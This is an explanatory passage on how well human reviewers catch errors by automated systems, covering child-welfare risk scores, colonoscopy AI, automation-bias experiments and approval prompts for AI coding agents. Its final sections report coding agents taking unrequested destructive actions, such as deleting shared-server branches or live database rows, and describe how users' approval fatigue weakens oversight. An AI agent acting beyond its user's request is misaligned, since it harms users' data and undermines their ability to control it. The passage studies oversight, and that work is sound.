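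The tool uses one model to estimate the chance that the child will be placed outside the home and a second to estimate the chance of another report. Each model produces a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score across both models and all the children in the family. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

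For more than a year, a glitch gave the tool some wrong inputs. Database queries returned zero for values that were not zero, so the calculation could leave out a family's past involvement with the county. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and checked what workers had done when the displayed score was wrong. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. Their data included 11,802 calls, some from before the county began using the tool.

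Workers went against wrong scores more often than right ones. They closed 34 percent of all calls that carried the mandatory label, but 43 percent of those that should not have carried it. The difference was larger when the displayed score understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise.

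When a call should have carried the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to send it for investigation whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Later visits by social workers suggest that these decisions were sound. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

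Two sources of information made this possible. The workers knew what the caller had reported, which the tool did not use. A caller might report that a child was home alone that evening, while the records contained nothing recent about the family. Workers could also open the administrative records and see the history that the glitch had turned into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not separate the two, so they could not tell how much came from expert judgment and how much from reading the correct data.

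The workers did less well when the displayed score was too high. They still sent 57 percent of the wrongly labelled calls for investigation, and below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to their decisions. Some of those investigations may have been right, because even a correct score only estimates risk, and a worrying call can justify visiting a family with a low score. For the same reason, closing a call with a high but correct score was not necessarily a mistake.

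Most displayed scores were also equal or close to the correct ones, so workers seldom had to recognise that a score was badly wrong. The glitch affected only some inputs, and some mismatches arose because people's roles in a case changed later, for instance when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. The displayed score was the highest of several, so one child's score could be too low without changing it if a sibling's was higher.

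De-Arteaga and colleagues point to another advantage these workers had, which may not last. The county had trained them to decide without a score, so they already knew how to read the records and weigh a call. The researchers ask whether people who start the job after the tool is introduced would do as well.

### Bainbridge's argument about fading skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the same concern about factories and aircraft more than 30 years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers automate whatever they can, often because they regard human operators as unreliable, and leave the operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators must also monitor the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

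Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that the operator no longer uses. Experienced operators can move an industrial process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Bainbridge argued that such physical skills deteriorate without practice. An expert who has spent years watching the system may therefore perform like a beginner when it fails.

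Knowledge fades as well. People recall things more easily when they use them often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching can't fully replace this, because operators won't understand or remember much of what they have never applied. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so.

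These losses matter most when an operator has to take over. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the operator is likely to need unusual actions and more skill than normal operation requires. The better the automation works, the less often operators practise, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

An organisation may install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. If the computer uses more factors and works faster than the person, the person cannot follow each step and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. When the person disagrees with the result, it is unclear which decision should stand, since the organisation chose the computer over human judgment for that task.

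Bainbridge also explained why the problem might take years to appear. The first people to monitor an automated plant had run it by hand, and the new systems were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have that experience. Allegheny's call workers in 2016 and 2017 were like that first generation.

The argument applies only partly to people who review decisions on paper. Unlike an operator who has to take control of a running chemical process, a benefits investigator usually has time to look things up. But the claim that knowledge needs use and feedback still applies. An investigator who only confirms or rejects the software's findings may gradually forget how to build a case from the original records. Bainbridge drew on studies of industrial operators and did not measure how quickly this happens, but later research in medicine has begun to.

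### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked what happens when doctors who have become used to these tools work without them.

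The researchers studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

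Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without AI, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

The result may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have worked faster or seen different kinds of patients. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether haste contributed. The two centres with the highest detection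 rates in the first period also had the largest falls, which could partly reflect unusually good initial results.

The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, below the 28.4 percent they had found before they had the tool, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate both with and without AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

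Even if the tool did cause the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. A change of habit seems more likely. The researchers suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. The distinction matters because a reviewer who has stopped searching carefully might resume at once, unless they have also forgotten what to look for.

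In a letter to the journal under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that "skill reallocation" might describe the change better than deskilling. Doctors who can rely on AI to mark growths may spend less effort on scanning each image and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. That would be harmless if they kept enough unaided skill for when the AI was missing or wrong. The fall in detection without AI, if real, suggests that they may not have. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

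### The Norwegian follow-up

A larger study in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

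| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31 percent, but a smaller fall is still possible.

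The trial has its own weaknesses. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. That group's last phase came, on average, well over a year after its first, so doctors who were still learning may have improved enough to hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues make the same point about a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI also held steady.

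Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, and his Norwegian co-authors suggest that the results differed because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days during the period when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm may therefore fade once the AI is gone. That would be good news for a hospital that withdraws its AI, but it is less reassuring for a reviewer, who keeps working with the system and so is closer to the position of the Polish doctors.

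The evidence is still limited. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) found only one study, the Polish one, that directly tested what happens to doctors' unaided performance. The review classed the Polish result as a "signal", a category for findings from single studies or from designs that leave other explanations open. It did not include the Norwegian trial, which makes a large and lasting loss of skill look less likely, at least in this task.

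### Whether overseeing AI agents erodes the overseer's knowledge

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and testing a program, and often ask a person to approve what they do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it. An overseer needs to know the subject, keep track of what the agent is doing and question its choices. But the more of the task the agent does, the fewer chances the overseer has to look for evidence, compare approaches and work through problems.

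They cite research on experienced software developers who had become mentally distant from the code they were supposed to review and found even simple faults hard to fix. Some assumed that an agent would follow its plan. This is close to Bainbridge's point about needing a current picture of the process. Someone who approved a program in stages, rather than writing it, may have to work out from the beginning why each part is there.

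Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge did not describe. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired or poorly informed overseers approve confident summaries without checking them, training may favour confident summaries over accurate ones. The next overseer would then learn less about what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how developers train these systems and do not report observing the full loop.

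Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that the effects on thinking are real but modest, and that people will adapt by learning when to trust agents, as they learned to use search engines and autocomplete. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. Following a plan with many steps is much harder than judging a web page. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to form good habits, and they cite users' own reports of declining attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI.

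The reply shows that search engines are a poor comparison, but it doesn't establish that overseers lose knowledge permanently. Much of the evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, and writing an essay with AI is different from reviewing an essay. Reduced brain activity during a task may mean only that the task has become easier. A direct test would follow the same overseers for months or years and measure how well they could do the underlying work alone. The Norwegian trial came close to such a test in medicine, and its results fit the view that people can keep their skills or recover them.

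The case for lasting harm is stronger for people who never learned to do the work unaided. Mitchell and colleagues warn that someone who learns a task with an AI agent may never acquire the knowledge needed to oversee the agent. Neither colonoscopy study tested this, since even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 examinations before the trial began. Allegheny's researchers could not test it either, because their data ended in December 2017, less than a year and a half after the tool came into use.

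## Whether the reviewer notices: automation complacency and automation bias

Reviewers who have the missing knowledge must still notice that it bears on the case. Allegheny's call workers often did, since they overrode wrong risk scores more often than right ones. People in experiments with simulated cockpits and medical images have done much worse, and many missed errors they could have found on their own.

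Psychologists distinguish two ways reviewers miss a system's errors: automation complacency, or reduced checking, and automation bias, which includes deferring to the system when it raises no warning as well as when it makes a suggestion. For example, a physician who has found nothing wrong with the first 30 prescription renewals of the day may become complacent, stop opening the patients' charts and miss any warnings in the later ones. A physician with automation bias might open every chart, read a note about stomach pain and still approve the blood thinner because the system reported no problem. Requiring physicians to open every chart might help the first physician, but it would not help the second, who already does so.

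*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on five experiments, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. An error of commission is following an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Either complacency or automation bias can therefore produce an error of commission, and a reader usually can't tell which one did from a record of the final decision.

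Errors of omission and commission are easiest to separate when a person monitors equipment. In a review like Utah's, every case arrives with a proposed decision, so if the system fails to detect an ulcer, the physician sees a recommendation to renew. A physician who approves it follows a wrong recommendation, as in an error of commission, but also misses a problem the system didn't flag, as in an error of omission. Evidence on both kinds of error is therefore relevant to reviewers.

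### Why attention moves away from a reliable system

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both problems and concluded that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. When the system is reliable, someone with other work to do usually loses nothing by looking away from it.

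If a system makes one error in 200 cases, a reviewer who stops checking gets the same outcome in the other 199. The reviewer notices the time saved immediately, but may not learn of the missed error for months, if ever. Each unchecked case that turns out well makes it easier to skip the next check. The worker in Lijo's model deliberately cut back on checking, based on a calculation, but a reviewer's attention can also drift without any such decision.

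*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and the researchers measured how well participants detected the routine's failures. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a low or high level for some participants and alternated between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

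After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer failures than people using the one with varying reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied, so the failures were evidently not too hard to see. People in the busier condition probably missed failures because of where they were directing their attention, and the changes in reliability may have given the varying-reliability group a reason to keep looking.

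A physician who spends a morning only reviewing renewals may therefore notice more than one who fits them in between appointments. But *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites earlier research that found automation bias even in people with a single task. The bias depended more on mental load than on the number of tasks, and people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was hard to verify. Reading a long medical history to confirm one renewal can be demanding enough without any other work.

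### Monitoring with and without an automated aid

Skitka tested whether an automated aid makes people miss things they would otherwise notice. Eighty students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid. All of them used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered a red zone. The aid announced these events and told the students how to respond. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always accurate.

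Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups had the same map and gauges on the screen. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the others. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If a mistake on one of those 12 events were twice as serious as a mistake on any other, the aid would do more harm than good.

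Excessive trust doesn't explain these errors well. The students who used the aid underestimated its reliability but relied on it anyway. It announced 94 percent of events, while their average estimate was about 81 percent. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, although this correlation doesn't show that the feeling caused the errors.

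Because students might take a computer simulation less seriously than pilots take flying, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, studied professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew simulated scenarios that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. When they described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. This is a problem for any organisation that relies on reviewers' accounts of what they checked, since a physician, for example, may sincerely report having seen a normal blood test that was never in the file.

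In a later experiment in the NASA report, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. Some participants were told they could verify the aid's instructions, others were told they must, and others were told what automation bias is and how to avoid it. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research as a whole and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They also found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Training might still reduce these problems.

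### Why reviewers miss rare errors more often

Romeo and Conti note that greater accuracy can strengthen users' trust in a system and make automation bias more likely. A reviewer may therefore miss a larger share of a more accurate system's errors. Falling attention is one cause, but this can also happen to a reviewer who examines every case with equal care.

Most signs of an error are ambiguous. Imagine a reviewer who feels that something is off in 80 percent of the cases the system gets wrong and in 10 percent of those it gets right. If the system is wrong in 20 percent of cases, that feeling is correct two times out of three and is clearly worth following up. If the system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, the feeling is correct only about 7 percent of the time, even though the reviewer is just as perceptive. Because most doubts are now false alarms, a busy reviewer will learn to ignore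 them and will miss some real errors as a result.

Rare errors also give reviewers little practice at spotting them. A physician who sees one wrong renewal a year has little chance to learn what wrong renewals look like, especially if nobody reports back on the ones the physician missed.

Experiments may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work. Researchers need enough errors to measure, so they usually include far more than a working system would produce. Participants may also be more alert because they know someone is studying them. On the other hand, a participant's mistakes harm nobody, so some people might check more carefully when a real patient is involved.

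### Radiologists and other image readers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known medical experiment on automation bias. As Sánchez describes it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

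When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists did so 19.8 percent of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8 percent and very experienced ones 45.5 percent. The radiologists did not read the images without a suggestion, so part of the difference may come from the help that correct suggestions gave them. Sánchez also points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists but not how often it does so at work.

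Experience protected the radiologists only partly. Romeo and Conti report that less experienced radiologists made more errors of commission, accepting categories that were too high, but that errors of omission were about equally common in all groups. Experienced readers may find it easier to reject a finding they can inspect than to search for one nobody has pointed out.

An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews tested the second situation directly. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations, both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they detected) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. They had the skill to find most of these cancers but used it less when the AI flagged nothing. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.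 But it compares the same readers on the same cases, so it comes closer than the mammogram experiment to measuring how much detection falls when the AI misses a cancer.

A similar problem appears with electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Romeo and Conti describe a 2018 study by Bond and colleagues in which 30 physicians saw automated diagnoses, half of them incorrect. When the diagnosis was wrong, cardiology fellows interpreted about 42 percent of the recordings correctly, and the other physicians about 27 percent.

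The table brings together the shares of errors that people caught in these experiments. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Participants | What the system got wrong | Frequency of that error | Share caught | Share caught without the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, simulated flying | Failed to announce an event | 6 of 100 events | 59% | 97% |
| Students, simulated flying | Gave a wrong instruction | 6 of 100 events | 35% | — |
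| Inexperienced radiologists | Suggested a wrong category | 12 of 40 images | 20% | — |
| Very experienced radiologists | Suggested a wrong category | 12 of 40 images | 46% | — |
| Cardiology fellows | Gave a wrong diagnosis | Half of diagnoses | 42% | — |
| Other physicians, same recordings | Gave a wrong diagnosis | Half of diagnoses | 27% | — |
| Breast-screening readers | Missed a cancer | Deliberately high | 39% | 71% |

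In the cost model's invented example, review paid for itself once the chance of noticing reached about 21 percent, which corresponds to a catch rate of about 15 percent. Every figure in the table is above that. However, missing knowledge mattered in only 2 percent of the cases in that example, and participants in most of these experiments met errors far more often. Catch rates could well be lower when errors are that rare, and these experiments can't show by how much.

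Planted errors might also differ from the errors that real systems make. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real AI model that had done well in laboratory tests but poorly on X-rays from an Australian hospital. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. The 94 participants, a mix of students and qualified radiographers, judged each image alone before seeing the AI's output. The output improved their accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among the students, when the patient had an abnormality. Wrong advice can therefore do harm even when the errors come from a real system and people have already formed an opinion. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which was appropriate given how often it was wrong.

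### Physicians and language models

Physicians now also review text written by language models, such as clinical notes and replies to patients. A draft can contain a false statement or leave out something that matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which missing information accounted for 54 to 86 percent of all errors.

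Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians noticed errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to notice. That is a better result for omissions than the imaging studies would suggest, although both rates could be low. In a 2024 study by Matzen and colleagues, cited by Romeo and Conti, users had more trouble detecting targets that an AI had missed than detecting its false alarms. The difference may come from the task. Someone reading a reply to a patient's question can compare it with the question, while a radiologist looking for an unflagged cancer has to search the whole image.

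Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group received the suggestions unaltered. For the other group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

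Newer trials have moved closer to ordinary practice, with mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports a sign of overreliance among physicians who received suggestions from a voice-based assistant while questioning a simulated patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real consultations that found no sign of physicians copying the chatbot's assessments. When the researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with a case, they did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

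The second trial is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would catch its errors. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, their notes would look the same whether or not they followed it. The cases in which it was wrong might also be too rare to change the overall pattern.

Researchers disagree about whether people defer more to machines than to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Romeo and Conti describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues on financial cooperation, in which participants relied more on advice labelled as AI-generated, even when it contradicted other information they had. If the first result holds more generally, another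 physician's incorrect opinion could mislead a reviewer as much as an AI's. A second reviewer would then add more protection by judging the case without seeing the first decision.

### What protects a reviewer

**Expertise** helps, but experts still make many of the same errors. Romeo and Conti review a wound-assessment study by Kücking and colleagues in which professionals who were better at diagnosis or had specific training in wound care were less likely to agree with wrong AI recommendations. But experts' opinions of AI advice do not reliably predict whether they follow it. Radiologists in a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while people with extensive knowledge relied on it in the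 most balanced way.

More time can also help. In another study from the same review, Cao and colleagues limited how long people could look at a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. The suggestion influenced people more when they had less time to decide, and more time with the problem beforehand made them more confident in their own judgment. The effects varied by task, and people resisted suggestions better on spatial reasoning problems, even when short of time.

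For a similar reason, reviewers can be asked to form an opinion before seeing the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer, including one in which they had to decide first and could then revise. The designs reduced reliance on wrong answers more than explanations did, but participants liked them less because they took more effort. However, Cabitza and colleagues found that physicians who judged first sometimes held on to their initial view when the AI disagreed, and sometimes trusted the AI too much later because it had agreed with them. Reviewers can also reject good advice, so a design that makes them more independent isn't necessarily an improvement.

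The evidence is less encouraging for organisations that hope to improve checking by making someone responsible for the result. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them, but conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In a study of hiring decisions, Kupfer and colleagues similarly found that emphasising people's responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they verified an AI's recommendations. Telling them about its possible errors did, and more thorough verification led to more accurate decisions.

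Showing reviewers why a system reached its decision does not reliably help them spot its mistakes. Romeo and Conti conclude from the 35 studies they reviewed that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. In one study, heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In other studies, complex explanations added to mental load, while very simple ones increased reliance on wrong advice.

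Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations produced after the prediction and do not reproduce how the model reached it. A persuasive explanation can increase trust in right and wrong answers alike. Explanations are also limited to the information in the system, so an explanation for renewing a blood thinner cannot mention an ulcer missing from that information. It may accurately list a stable dose, no reported side effects and a recent prescription. A physician could still learn from this list by asking what else should be on it, but that takes as much effort as reviewing the case without an explanation.

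Some experiments have found no general tendency to follow automated advice. In a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), people deciding whether to end teachers' contracts followed a low score more readily when the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than when it was Dutch. Two other studies in Romeo and Conti's review also found that people mainly followed advice that confirmed what they already believed. Such a reviewer would catch only the errors that conflict with their expectations. Whether this protects anyone depends on whether those expectations come from expertise or prejudice.

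### Planted errors and missing judgment

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the errors, and participants had the evidence they needed to spot them. Students could read the gauges, and radiologists could examine the tissue. The experiments are good tests of noticing because a lack of access to the facts can't explain the misses. Some of the results also apply directly to gaps in a system's knowledge. When an AI overlooks a cancer that a radiologist can recognise, the system lacks expert judgment, and the eye-tracking study found that readers used their own expert judgment less when the AI was present.

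If a patient never mentioned an ulcer, nothing on the screen contradicts the renewal, so the physician has to remember the patient or think of a question the system did not ask. That may be harder than reading a gauge. But a physician who treated the ulcer last month might think of it as soon as the patient's name appears, without checking anything. Complacency might therefore affect this kind of knowledge less than it affects the habit of searching an image. Allegheny's call workers had heard the callers' accounts themselves, which may be one reason they resisted wrong scores better than most participants in these experiments.

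The experiments provide even less evidence about unwritten rules and the purpose of a decision. To plant an error, a researcher must know the right answer and be able to defend it, so the method favours cases on which experts agree. An error would be hard to plant in the dispute over whether a refill is an administrative task or a new medical judgment, because the two sides disagree about what counts as an error.

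Researchers could test more closely whether reviewers use facts outside the system's data. They could let physicians learn something about a patient in one appointment, some weeks later have a system propose a decision that doesn't account for it, and count how often the physicians act on what they know.

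## People and automated checks as reviewers of AI agents

AI agents usually use a language model to choose the steps of a task as they go. A chatbot asked to fix a program replies with text, while an agent can open the files, change them, run the program and try again. Programmers have adopted agents quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31 percent of developers used them and a smaller one from April 2026 in which 59 percent did.

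Many agents ask their users before they act, which makes those users reviewers. These users have an advantage over most of the reviewers described so far, because they set the task and know what they wanted.

### What a permission prompt asks of the user

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. This request, called a permission prompt, shows the proposed action, and the user approves or rejects it.

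Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same program, some on the user's own computer and others on a server the team shares. The agent found matching branches on the server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

Anyone who sees the prompt for that command has to work out what it will do and whether that is what they asked for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action and on whether it fitted the task. In the branches case, the agent doesn't know what the user meant by "old branches". The user can explain this at once, but only after noticing that the command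 reaches the shared server.

Many prompts make this hard to notice. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show only the command, on a single line. More detailed displays, such as previews of changes, usually accompany file edits and whole plans.

The effect of even a short command can be hard to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do to the files, and in 80 the user had turned the prompts off.

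Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person overseeing an agent is also trying to get their own work done with it. After enough prompts, many users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. It resembles automation complacency, but users are under added pressure because the agent does nothing until they answer.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

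Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also ran these commands through auto mode, an automated check that decides on actions in the user's place.

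The testers rejected 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check blocked 89 percent. The published counts imply the full breakdown.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have caught little that the check missed. They rejected about 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

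About 17 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5 percent of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless Anthropic randomised the timing, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

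The testers worked on an artificial project, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They also lacked much of the knowledge that makes a user's review valuable. A developer who knows that a database holds the only copy of the customer records has a strong reason to stop a command that deletes it. Anthropic, which makes the product, published the result while announcing that the check would become the default. The experiment also used the kind of command that the check is designed to block.

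For these reasons, 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers catch on their own projects. The same reasons are less likely to explain the gap between people and the automated check, because the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the check.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. These were real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. However, users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the work they were doing.

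### Approval fatigue in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, which is more revealing. They evidently disagree with the agent quite often when they can compare its proposal with what they wanted, so one option for reviews is to ask people to approve plans. But a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure what share of flawed plans users catch.

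Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of preference. Software that treats them as a standing preference may extend permissions that the user never really considered.

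Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, 105 of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code. Of these 105, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

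Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These self-reports do not show that awareness causes carelessness, but they do suggest that a warning about incidents is unlikely to be enough to ensure careful review.

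Developers who inspected diffs, which show code before and after a change, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without looking.

### Everyday tasks and unwanted actions

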